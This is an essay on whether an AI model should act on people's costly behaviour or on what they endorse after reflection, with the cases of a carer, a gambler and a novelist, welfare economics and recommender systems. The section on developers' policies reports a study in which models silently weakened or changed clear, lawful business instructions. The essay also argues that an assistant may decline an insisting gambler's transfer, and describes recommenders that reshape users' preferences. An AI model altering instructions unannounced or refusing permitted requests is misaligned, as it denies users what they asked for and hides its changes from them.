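Suppose the gambler's assistant tells him what it has inferred from his bets, and he thinks it over and disagrees. If the assistant acts on its inference anyway, it overrides him. This goes further than correcting a careless remark, because he has already considered the evidence. The case for overriding people is a short argument:

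1. Costly acts are better evidence of a person's interests than statements are.
2. Reflective endorsement is a kind of statement.
3. An assistant should act on the best evidence of a person's interests.
4. So when a costly act conflicts with what the person endorses on reflection, the assistant should go by the costly act.

The argument has some appeal. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, points out that choices reflect priorities people have tested in real life, that they leave records anyone can check, and that people who aren't eloquent or introspective can still make them. For example, a man may visit his brother in prison every week without being able to explain why. Calm reflection can also go wrong, as when someone reasons at length that a relationship that failed before will work this time.

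The evidence on cravings, commitment contracts and addiction supports the opening claim only for some sacrifices. The person has to understand what they are giving up, have a reasonable set of options, choose freely and not be acting on an urge.

### Sacrifices by people with few options

Edelman imagines a woman called Janet who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way she can feed her children. Suppose the job causes her 50 units of misery and her children's security is worth 60 to her. Another mother values her children's security just as much, but gets it from a pleasant job that causes her only 5 units of misery. Janet's sacrifice mainly shows how bad her alternatives were, but an assistant that ranked the two women by what they gave up would conclude that she cared far more about her children, or even that she was attached to the job. Edelman suggests that she would prefer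 a better situation, so an assistant would serve her better by looking for other work than by finding her extra shifts.

Poverty often makes people give up a lot to get a little. A man with no savings may pay $30 to borrow $200 for two weeks, while a richer man would take the $200 from his own account without paying a fee.

Edelman would ask Janet how she came to choose the job. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, she probably considered many different options, and her choice reflects something she values. But if she was desperate for any wage that would feed them, she probably considered only jobs, and her choice reflects her circumstances more than her values.

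Edelman also asks whether a person would be glad to let a clone do the task for them. Most drivers watch the road only to avoid a crash and would happily leave it to the clone. Someone who is honest with her friends because she thinks honesty is part of friendship would want to be honest with them herself. The two years' salary the carer gave up doesn't show which kind of reason she has, so an assistant could ask whether she would hand over to a nurse who was just as kind and skilful. If she would be relieved, she mainly wants her father to be safe and comfortable, and there may be other ways to achieve that. If she would still want to do it herself, looking after him is part of what she values.

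Edelman concedes that these interviews require more introspection than a simple choice, and that the answers are harder to verify. The answers are also statements, so an assistant can't interpret the carer's sacrifice without relying on the kind of evidence that the sacrifice was supposed to outrank.

### Whether endorsement is only another statement

People express both stated preferences and reflective endorsement in words, but the two differ as evidence. The carer may tell a friend in passing that her career comes first. She may also reach that conclusion after spending a weekend going through her savings, her father's needs and the job she turned down. In the second case she has already taken her sacrifice into account, so an assistant that has only the sacrifice to go on has little reason to overrule her. She could still misread her own history, but the assistant would need some reason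 to think so besides the history itself.

Endorsement may also be more than evidence of a person's interests, since some philosophers hold that a considered decision partly settles what those interests are. The assistant may know more than the carer about some of the facts she needs, such as how long her savings will last and how her father would manage in a nursing home. But she also has to decide how much her work matters compared with being there for him, and that question may have no answer until she decides. Her decision then affects what she plans and what she later counts as success or failure.

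A person's decision can't settle everything. The nurse who endorsed a 10% pension contribution didn't know she was ill, and Jake, who said he cared more about drugs than about people, could no longer picture a life without cocaine. But both could recognise these flaws if someone showed them what they had missed. An assistant that spots such a flaw can point it out and ask the person again.

Philosophers such as Peter Railton have developed a more demanding standard, the ideal adviser theory. On this view, what is good for you is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want for you as you are now. What you actually endorse is then only evidence of what this adviser would want for you. This would revive the argument for overriding what you endorse, since a sacrifice you make might sometimes be better evidence.

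It is hard to say which changes would improve a person's judgement and which would merely turn them into someone else. Suppose a month's silent retreat makes nearly everyone who attends stop caring about their career. A version of the carer who had attended would have more experience, but it isn't obvious that she would be a better judge of whether the actual carer should go back to work. We could ask whether the actual carer approves of the retreat, but then we are relying on her actual attitudes again. If we ask instead whether her ideal adviser would approve, we must already know which version of her is ideal.

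An adviser who knew every relevant fact might also think so differently from the carer that she could not follow the advice or see why she should take it. The theory works best for simple factual mistakes, such as planning to return to a firm that has closed, and an assistant can correct those by telling her the facts.

### The search for true preferences

Consumer sovereignty is a traditional principle in economics that people should decide for themselves what is good for them. Economists long took this to mean accepting whatever people chose. After experiments exposed inconsistencies in people's choices, many behavioural economists turned to "true" preferences, which people would act on if nothing distorted their choices.

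DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* recounts an objection by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden. Joe must choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He cares about his health and often regrets eating cake, but he also believes that life should include small pleasures and some spontaneity. He decides that this is a time to be spontaneous when the cake is in front of him, but changes his mind later when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. An economist who says that Joe truly prefers fruit has to show that he reasoned badly in the cafeteria and well at the mirror. Infante and colleagues think economists simply assume this, as if Joe had a rational agent inside him whose opinions never depended on the setting. Sugden would prefer to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their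 preferences are consistent.

The same objection applies to an assistant that tells the carer her resignation shows what she really wants, because the assistant has picked one of her choices and attributed it to her true self. Sugden's criticism also makes it harder to argue that what a person endorses reveals her true self. A better reason to follow the carer's considered decision is that she made it knowing the relevant facts and will have to live with the results.

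DesRoches tries to defend the idea of true preferences by tying them to value commitments. Joe is committed to his health if he sees good reasons to protect it, feels positively about it and keeps the same attitude across settings. DesRoches counts Joe's eating in line with this commitment as evidence that Joe is better off.

DesRoches also compares two ways for Joe to resist the cake. He can just stick to his plan, or he can first drink a litre of water, which is uncomfortable but reduces his craving. He has the same commitment and eats the same fruit either way. The discomfort shows only that he found another way to keep to his plan, so an assistant that judged commitment by sacrifice would be wrong to infer a stronger commitment if he drank the water.

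Bernheim and Rangel, who also developed the theory of hot and cold modes, proposed a welfare criterion that does not require a true self. In their view, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They count choices across all the conditions in which the person decides, except those that an analyst has good reason to exclude. Suppose the gambler has a spare $600:

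| When he decides | What he does |
|---|---|
| Tuesday evening, with no football on | Keeps it |
| Sunday, after a loss | Keeps it |
| Saturday, during a match | Bets it |

He sometimes keeps the money and sometimes bets it, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options. Observing him on more occasions can't change that, because further observations can only remove rankings. If the analyst excludes Saturdays because excitement impairs the bettor's judgement, keeping the money comes out as better for him. If the analyst instead excludes the other days because the bettor isn't thinking about football then, betting comes out as better.

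Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that an analyst can't work out from preferences alone which conditions to exclude, and so has to bring in a view about what makes a choice authentic. The criterion is still useful because it gives no answer when someone's choices conflict, which gives an assistant a good reason to ask.

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and others criticised what they call the "preferentist" approach to alignment. According to Smart and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan's group identifies three assumptions behind it: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting an AI system to data about preferences makes it safe. The argument for overriding what a person endorses relies on the first assumption and on the further claim that sacrifices are the best data about preferences.

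Edelman and colleagues reply that someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. A ranking also leaves out her reasons, so a system can't work out what she would want in a new situation. They propose "thick" models of value, which would record what a person cares about and why, but concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

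### When choice and endorsement have both adapted

A person's actions and considered views can usually serve as a check on each other, but not if the same pressure produced both. For example, a woman might grow up in a family where sons study and daughters keep house, and turn down a university place to look after her younger brothers. Twenty years later she might say, after careful thought, that she never wanted to study. The political theorist Jon Elster called preferences like hers adaptive, and compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

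*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how willing they are to care for others, obey or speak up for themselves. If these scholars are right, people's considered views can be a poor guide to their interests, particularly among those who have had the fewest choices.

This is a problem for relying on endorsement, but it doesn't support overriding endorsement on the basis of behaviour. The same upbringing that taught the woman not to want university also led her to give it up, so her sacrifice isn't independent evidence that could correct her endorsement.

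An assistant also cannot dismiss a preference just because it adapted to circumstances. A footballer who fails to turn professional and comes to love teaching has adapted too, and nobody should talk him out of it. The test is whether the person would still approve of the preference if they knew how it arose and had a real alternative. For the woman who gave up university, an assistant could find an evening course and a way to pay for it, then ask whether she is interested. This gives her a better chance to reflect, and if she isn't interested, the assistant should accept her answer.

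Asking a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died. If an assistant asked the woman whether she was only doing what her family expected, it might create the doubt it then reported. It would do better to describe the course and its costs, and not mention her upbringing unless she did.

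### Acting on the best evidence

Even if the carer's sacrifice were the best evidence of her interests, the assistant might still do better by asking her. Suppose it is 75% sure that she would be better off spending another year with her father, and that a year on the wrong plan would leave her 20 units worse off. If it acts on its own estimate, her expected loss is 5 units (a quarter of 20).

The assistant could also show her the conflict and follow her answer. Suppose the conversation's time and discomfort count as a loss of 1, and her considered answer would be right 90% of the time, whichever plan is better. The expected loss from asking is then 3, with 1 from the conversation and 2 from the chance that she is wrong. Asking is better unless the assistant is more than 85% sure. In a smaller matter, where the wrong plan would mean a loss of only 4, the expected loss is 1 from acting and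 1.4 from asking, so the assistant needn't ask her.

Now suppose the assistant is 95% sure that she would be better off staying. If it asked her and she said she wanted to leave, it would still be 68% sure. If evidence were all that mattered, a sufficiently confident assistant would override her even after she told it what she wanted.

One reply is that an assistant will rarely be entitled to so much confidence. Behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reflects a person's values or a mistake, so the assistant's 95% confidence depends on assumptions about how she makes decisions. If it should have been only 75% sure that she should stay, her answer would lower that chance to 25%, and overriding her would probably harm her.

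Overriding her considered view also removes the best chance of finding out that an inference is wrong. If the assistant treats that view as just one more statement, she can't correct it by objecting, because it already gives her sacrifices more weight than her words. If it treats her view as final, it will discover many of its mistakes as soon as it tells her what it plans to do. This matters more when one model serves millions of people, since it could make the same mistake about every daughter who has left a job.

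Finally, the carer has a claim to run her own life whether or not she runs it well. Some philosophers count this autonomy as part of a person's welfare, so it belongs in the calculation. When the assistant is 95% sure and the carer says she wants to leave, following her has an expected loss of about 13.6 and overriding her has one of about 6.4. Following her is therefore the better choice only if the autonomy she would lose through an override is worth more than about 7. Anyone who puts a finite figure on autonomy has to accept that enough confidence and high enough stakes would justify an override. Other philosophers treat autonomy as a limit on what an assistant may do to people for their own good, and they would reject the calculation.

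Of these replies, I find the lack of any check on the assistant's errors the most persuasive, because it matters even to people who care only about results. It supports a firm rule that an assistant should not override a view someone holds after informed, unhurried thought. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes help people carry out plans it correctly expects them to regret.

The rule still lets an assistant delay acting on an instruction. Someone who is drunk, feverish or caught up in a match can't endorse anything on reflection, so a short pause doesn't override them, provided they decide for themselves once they have recovered. People can also tell their assistant in advance to hold back certain instructions. The person's condition or their own earlier decision justifies the delay, and the size of a past sacrifice doesn't strengthen that justification.

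### The carer, the gambler and the novelist

If the assistant planned the carer's year only from what she said, she could easily withdraw the job applications at first, but she might later turn down another offer when she had less left in savings. If it planned from her sacrifice, she might never notice the assumption behind the plan, and another year at home could make it harder to return to finance.

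Asking her about the apparent conflict might show that what she says and what she does are consistent. Her career may come first among the things she wants for herself, but only once her father is safe. In that case she needs a nursing home she trusts, or a brother who will pay for a carer three days a week. The assistant could mention the job she turned down and ask what would have made it possible for her to take it. It should then plan around her answer, even if it expects her to miss her father.

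It should also avoid telling her what her sacrifices mean. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people to study how people use language models as authorities on subjective personal questions. Participants were often unaware that they used models this way, and were dissatisfied once they saw the analysis. The group was small, but the finding is a reason to ask the carer what her sacrifices mean and let her work out the answer.

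The gambler's case is more urgent. He wants his last $600 in his betting account before the match ends. If the assistant treated his past losses as proof of what he values, it would override his wish to stop and transfer the money at once. If it acted on what he says on Sundays, it would refuse. But he has both asked for the transfer and said he wants to stop, and he may not have thought either statement through.

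The assistant should remind him that he has said he wants to stop, tell him that this is his last $600, and suggest waiting until Monday. If he waits, he would miss one bet, whereas the transfer could leave him with nothing. If he has already asked it to block such transfers, it should block this one. If he hasn't, and he insists, it could reasonably decline to make the transfer itself, as long as it says so openly and doesn't lock him out of his account.

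On a quiet day, the assistant should go through his losses with him and ask what he wants it to do next time. He might choose a block. Or he might decide, knowing what he has lost, to bet $20 a week, which he can afford. He would then be closer to Frankfurt's willing addict, and the assistant should respect his decision.

The argument for overriding doesn't apply to the novelist, because he hasn't given up anything for either writing or television. He hasn't written a page in twenty years, which is some evidence that he cares less about the book than he says, but present bias could also explain it. If the assistant followed his request, it would keep sending reminders that he dismisses, whereas if it followed how he spends his evenings, it would cancel the reminders and perhaps suggest a new television series.

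Because little is at stake, the assistant can send the fifth reminder and ask whether he wants to keep the reminders, change the time or stop. If he keeps them, it should carry on without comment. He may enjoy thinking of himself as someone who will write a novel one day, and dismissing a reminder is a small inconvenience by comparison. If he says he is frustrated with himself, the assistant could suggest something harder to ignore, such as promising a friend a chapter by the end of the month.

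### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 to have its models serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, or that a harder choice would serve the user's deeper commitments. But the user decides, and the model must not act on a prediction of that decision as if the user had already made it. This rules out the kind of override that the argument from costly behaviour recommends.

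The new Spec also has rules about evidence from past conversations, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes. Preferences that a model infers from context may never outrank explicit instructions from someone with the same or greater authority. The model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

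These rules fit the carer and the novelist better than the gambler. His order on Saturday and his wish on Sunday are both things he said, so a rule that puts instructions above inferences doesn't settle which to follow. Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives more weight to what people would endorse. Askell and colleagues accept people's reliance on Claude if those people would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude has to predict what a person would endorse, and its prediction may be wrong. Lawfare notes that the constitution lists people's autonomy and their wellbeing among at least fourteen values, in no particular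 order, for Claude to weigh against each other. This lets Claude respond to the details of the gambler's situation, but makes it harder for the gambler to predict what Claude will do.

Models don't always follow these policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms or a staff policy, and measured how often they weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models.

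The test did not involve inferring anyone's values from their sacrifices, and some of the changes may have improved the documents. Still, users can't consider a change they don't know about. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases to substituting its own judgement, but a user who hadn't noticed the change would have had no reason to ask.

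## How people act once they know their sacrifices are counted

An assistant that learns from sacrifices gives its users a reason to change what they sacrifice. If the carer learned that her assistant was planning the year around her father because she had turned down a job, she might apply for the next one just to influence the assistant, whether or not she wanted the job. Most of the evidence on such reactions comes from recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or posts to show someone next. These systems usually learn from what people click and how long they stay.

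### Why a long session can be worth little

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips at a party. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will move it out of reach.

In their model, two systems share control of a person watching a stream of videos. With probability *p*, a video hooks the impulsive system, and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate system decides whether to stay. Each video is worth *v* to the deliberate system on average until it has had enough, and after each one there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each video also takes up time that would be worth *W* to her elsewhere. She wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, but then watches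 another *p*/(1 − *p*) because she is hooked. A visit is therefore worth

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She wants five videos and gains 2 from each, so a visit would be worth 10 if nothing hooked her.

| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 6 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
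| 92% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her 1.5 worse off, so she stays away. If a company made its videos steadily more "moreish", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, her sessions would grow from 5 videos to nearly 15, and then she would stop visiting. The company couldn't predict this from the length of her sessions. She would also watch 14 videos if they became so satisfying that she wanted 14, but that visit would be worth 28.

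The company in this model wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only by misreading what they do. A video that keeps the impulsive system watching isn't always bad for people, since the deliberate system may also enjoy it more.

Time spent is a poor measure of sacrifice for the same reason. Of the 14 videos in the long session, she chose to give up time for five and drifted through the other nine. Her decision to visit is better evidence, because in this model the deliberate system makes it and accounts for the time she will waste. Visiting shows that she expects at least 14 units of enjoyment from a session that will take 14 units of her time. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the videos have probably become more moreish and less valuable.

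Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, apply the same idea to how often people return. They assume that a moreish session makes someone likelier to return soon, but that the effect fades fast, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer. After a single visit, the rate at which someone returns *t* days later is

*μ* + *Aβ*₁exp(−*β*₁*t*) + *Bβ*₂exp(−*β*₂*t*),

where *μ* is the usual rate, *A* measures the impulsive pull of the visit, *B* measures its usefulness, and *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂. Suppose *A* and *B* are equal, *β*₁ is 1 and *β*₂ is 0.1. Immediately after the visit, impulse adds ten times as much to the rate as usefulness does. Five days later, usefulness adds nine times as much as impulse.

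Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a system can separate the two effects using a record of visits. They tested the method only on simulated users and leave out long-term addiction. The gambler has returned to his betting app for eighteen months, so the method might well rate betting as useful to him. It could make the opposite mistake with a property website, because somebody who has just found a good flat there has no reason to go back.

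### People who try to teach the system

Real users often try to influence what a system learns about them, unlike the users in these models. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player always chose songs at random. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs per person, compared with 6.4 in the second.

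The researchers had also told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and spent less time on each song, so they may have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster. They also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned. This makes it less likely that they were only trying to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described doing similar things on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked because they didn't want to see too many of them.

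People will also give up money to teach an AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told another 103 nothing about training an AI. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) but treated fair offers no differently. In a second experiment, people did the same for an AI that only others would meet.

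The sacrifices were tiny. Participants received 5% of their winnings from just one of the 24 rounds, so rejecting $3 cost them less than a cent on average. The experiments show that people adjust small sacrifices when an AI learns from them, but can't show whether anyone would adjust a decision as large as the carer's resignation.

A rejected offer of $2 is some evidence that the participant wants AI systems to divide money fairly, but weaker evidence of what the same person would do if nothing were learning from the choice. However, the difference between how people act with and without an AI learning from them may not last. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept up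 their changed behaviour in a later session, although the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything. A system could therefore learn from behaviour that people adopted to train it, and that behaviour could then become a habit.

People may also make these sacrifices without much thought. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three experiments in which participants could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. Participants rejected the offers anyway, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. An assistant can't assume that a sacrifice reflects careful thought just because the person knew it would be counted.

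### Steering an algorithm with a small signal

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead people have to look before they benefit from teaching an algorithm. Here too, each user has a deliberate system, which determines whether they engage with an item, and an impulsive system, which determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to keep people engaged for as long as possible.

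One of Shirali's examples is a woman who plays music while she works. Calm music suits the work, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. Suppose each stretch of calm music is worth *r*(*b*) = 10 to her and each stretch of the singer *r*(*a*) = 8. Most other users prefer the singer, so the algorithm plays the singer unless it learns otherwise.

She can teach it by refusing to listen to the singer. This costs her 8 now and gains her 2 at every later step, when she gets calm music instead. She needs four later steps to make up the loss, or five steps in all. In general, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead more than

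*r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

steps. Looking ahead five steps is shorthand for giving each step 80% of the weight of the one before it. If she gives later steps less weight than that, she listens to the singer every time, and the algorithm has no reason to play anything else.

Now suppose the service adds a small button for showing a lack of interest. Pressing it costs her *c*, and the algorithm can see that she has pressed it. She no longer has to refuse the singer outright, but the algorithm still wants her time. It will switch to calm music only if she accepts the singer so rarely that calm music keeps her listening longer on average. Let *k* be the rate at which she stops listening to the singer, divided by the rate at which she stops listening to calm music. If she stays with the singer twice as long, *k* is 0.5, and she has to accept the singer slightly less than half the time. At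 the first step she therefore gets about *k* × *r*(*a*) − *c*, instead of the 0 she would get by refusing. The number of steps she has to look ahead falls to

(*r*(*b*) − (*k* × *r*(*a*) − *c*))/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)).

If pressing the button costs 1, she gets 4 − 1 = 3 at the first step, and the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Someone who looks ahead four steps would press the button but would not refuse the singer outright.

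The benefit shrinks as the button becomes more costly to press. The threshold is 4 steps if pressing it costs 2, and 4.5 if it costs 3. At a cost of 4, the threshold is back to 5 and the button no longer helps. A larger sacrifice doesn't make the message any more convincing in this model, and only puts people off sending it. Cost separates the applicants in Spence's model, but here a difference in taste can separate people, because those who prefer the singer have no reason to press a button that would bring them calm music.

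These results rest on strong assumptions. Users know what each item is worth to them, commit to a strategy, and want the same things throughout a session. The algorithm knows the strategy of each type of user. Both thresholds apply only when other people's tastes dominate what the algorithm plays by default. If enough users wanted calm music, the algorithm could start with it, and none of them would have to look far ahead. Shirali also leaves out the people who make the music, and the argument is mathematical, with no data from real users.

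It is doubtful that the gambler's deliberate system decides whether to engage on a Saturday afternoon, as the model assumes. On a Tuesday, though, he could probably give a small signal that he wants to stop, such as pressing a button that hides betting advertisements. An assistant that counted this signal could act on his wish without waiting for him to prove it with a large sacrifice.

### What happens when a system rewards cost

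Suppose an assistant told people that it gave the most weight to whoever sacrificed the most. Nora and her brother Tom own a holiday cottage, and their shared assistant has to decide who gets it for one week in August. The week is worth 10 to Nora and 8 to Tom. The assistant gives it to whoever works harder at scrubbing the cottage, which is already clean.

Tom and Nora each decide how much to scrub without knowing what the other will do. Neither can settle on a fixed amount. If Tom always put in 5 units of effort, Nora would put in slightly more, and Tom would then do better to stay at home. In equilibrium, both vary their effort unpredictably between 0 and 8 units. Nora puts in 4 units on average and Tom 3.2, and Tom still gets the week 40% of the time.

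| How the assistant decides | Chance that Nora gets the week | Average value of the week to the winner | Average effort wasted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most scrubbing | 60% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Payment | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The scrubbing is slightly better than a coin toss at identifying who cares more, but it uses up most of the week's value. If the cottage needed cleaning, less of the effort would be wasted.

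The rule also favours people who can make sacrifices more easily. Suppose an hour of scrubbing is a burden of 1 for Tom, who is retired, and 2 for Nora, who works long hours. Nora would stop at five hours even if that were certain to win her the week, while Tom would go on to eight. Treiman and colleagues mention research on the social effects of algorithms that some groups can manipulate more easily than others.

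People can also fake a sacrifice. Once the man who plays the online game knows that his assistant counts missed dinners, he can skip one he was dreading and say how sorry he is to miss it. The assistant then has to rely on his word for what the dinner was worth to him, which counting sacrifices was meant to avoid.

### Payments and points

Payments can show how much people care without wasting their effort. The assistant could ask Nora and Tom what the week is worth to them, give it to whoever names the higher figure, and charge the winner the lower one. If Nora truthfully says 10 and Tom says 8, Nora gets the week and pays 8. She would still have paid 8 if she had said 9, but if she had said 7, she would have lost a week that was worth 2 more to her than its price. Neither of them can do better than tell the truth. The money has to go to someone else, such as a charity, because Tom would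 have a reason to exaggerate if he received it.

This is a simple case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges or pays people according to how their reports affect everyone else. Nora gives up nothing by naming a figure, but the figure is credible because it may commit her to paying.

Many people find it hard to put a price on what they want, so Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask them to compare options instead. In their main example, an electricity company wants households to shift some of their heating or laundry to other times. The company asks households which of two schedules they would prefer, estimates from the answers how much each change would bother them, and works out the schedules and payments.

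Landolt and colleagues prove that a household has little to gain by lying if the company asks enough questions. Asking four times as many questions roughly halves the possible gain. The proof assumes that households follow the logistic choice rule, that the company knows how consistently they choose, and that their costs depend in a simple way on features the company can observe. The researchers tested the method in a numerical study of a local electricity market.

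Payments still favour people with money. If each dollar matters twice as much to Nora as to Tom, she will offer only $5 for the week, and Tom will get it for $5 even though Nora values it more.

A limited budget for votes avoids this problem. Suppose Nora and Tom each get 80 points a year to spend on decisions about the cottage, and the points used on each decision are the square of the votes cast, so that 4 votes use 16 points and 8 use 64. If Nora cares twice as much about August as about Christmas, and a vote is equally likely to change either decision, she does best to cast 8 votes for August and 4 for Christmas. The assistant can then see how much more she cares about August. If every vote used one point, she would do best to spend all 80 on August, and the assistant would learn only that she cares more about August.

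Points treat rich and poor equally, but they can't show that one person cares more than another about everything. Nora would get the same 80 points as Tom even if every week at the cottage mattered twice as much to her. Payments allow that comparison, but only in terms of money.

An assistant with a single user doesn't need to compare people. It could ask the novelist to divide next week's seven evenings between writing, television and friends, so that each evening he gave to writing would leave one fewer for the other two.

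### Systems that gain from people's sacrifices

Nora and Tom's assistant has nothing to gain from the scrubbing, but some companies profit when their users give things up. Suppose a bookmaker owned the gambler's assistant, and the assistant judged how much he valued betting by how much he lost. Each loss would raise its estimate, so it would suggest more bets, which would lead to more losses. The bookmaker would make money from each loss, and the assistant would seem, from its records, to be serving the gambler well.

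A system can also change what people want. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences, and that it can predict users better by making them more predictable. They cite simulations in which this happened. An assistant that scored itself by how much people would give up for its suggestions would have a similar incentive to create strong attachments.

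Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is to choose content using the preferences people would have had if they had never used the system. Another is to penalise preference changes that would not have happened under random recommendations. A third is to stop the algorithm from changing people's preferences as a means to its goal.

Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes in their preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually taught him to enjoy them would help him. They argue that a system has to learn people's "meta-preferences", or preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. These are much like the second-order desires that Frankfurt described. The system could ask permission before recommending something likely to change what a person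 wants. Their short position paper has no experiments, and they concede that a recommender might learn to change people's meta-preferences as well.

They also suggest that a system should tell people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. The carer's assistant could tell her that it had counted her resignation as a sign of how much her father mattered to her, and she could ask it to stop. This would show her how the assistant makes inferences, which someone would need to know to stage a sacrifice. But when only the plan for her own year is at stake, she has little to gain by misleading it. The risk is greater when an assistant divides something between several people, as with the cottage, or when the assistant's owner profits from what people give up.

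## How the inference could be tested

To test whether an assistant should plan the carer's year from her words or from her sacrifice, a researcher needs a standard for her interests that is independent of both. Judging the plans by what she says or by her later behaviour would favour the plan based on the same kind of evidence.

Any standard for the carer's interests needs a normative assumption as well as facts. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which a decision can go wrong. People may misunderstand their options, fail to pick the option that best serves their aims, or have the wrong aims. Researchers can detect misunderstandings by checking what people believe, and can sometimes detect failures to pick the best option. But Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone's aims are wrong.

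### Five imperfect standards

Researchers could ask people later whether they regret what they did. However, the gambler will regret a bet that lost and be pleased with one that won, even if he made both in the same way. The carer knows what two years with her father were like, but can only imagine two years in finance. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead defines regret as what a user loses by following a recommendation. That definition doesn't depend on the user's mood, but to calculate the loss, researchers must already know what each option was worth to the user.

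People who have tried both options can compare them from experience. But short trials favour whatever pleases people quickly, and two weeks of running may make someone's legs sore without making them fitter. A trial can also form habits that change what someone wants. Some choices can't be tried both ways, since the carer can't spend the same year at home and at the office.

People can report their wellbeing without saying which option was right, so these reports don't directly favour words or actions. But they may miss something important, since the carer could be tired and lonely and still be right to think that she belongs with her father. They can also fail to reflect a change in how people spend their time, as the happiness ratings did in the digital addiction experiment.

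A fourth standard is whether people keep an assistant's policy when they are free to drop it. However, they may keep it out of inertia, as people do with pension defaults. Researchers could make people choose afresh, but people may not recognise which policy is better, as Ellis and Huang found in their lottery experiment.

Finally, researchers could show people a conflict in their own choices and let them revise those choices after thinking about it. Whoever presents the conflict can influence how people resolve it, which weakens this standard.

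Bernheim and colleagues tested some shortcuts that would avoid these difficulties, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. One shortcut treats low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. Another gives people a similar task that has a right answer and, if the same pattern of choices appears there, treats it as a mistake in both tasks. The first implied that people who don't avoid small risks are making a mistake, while the second implied that people who do avoid them are. Follow-up experiments showed that people often felt unsure only because they didn't know whether a lottery would pay out, so low confidence is a poor reason to dismiss someone's choice.

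### Letting people reconsider

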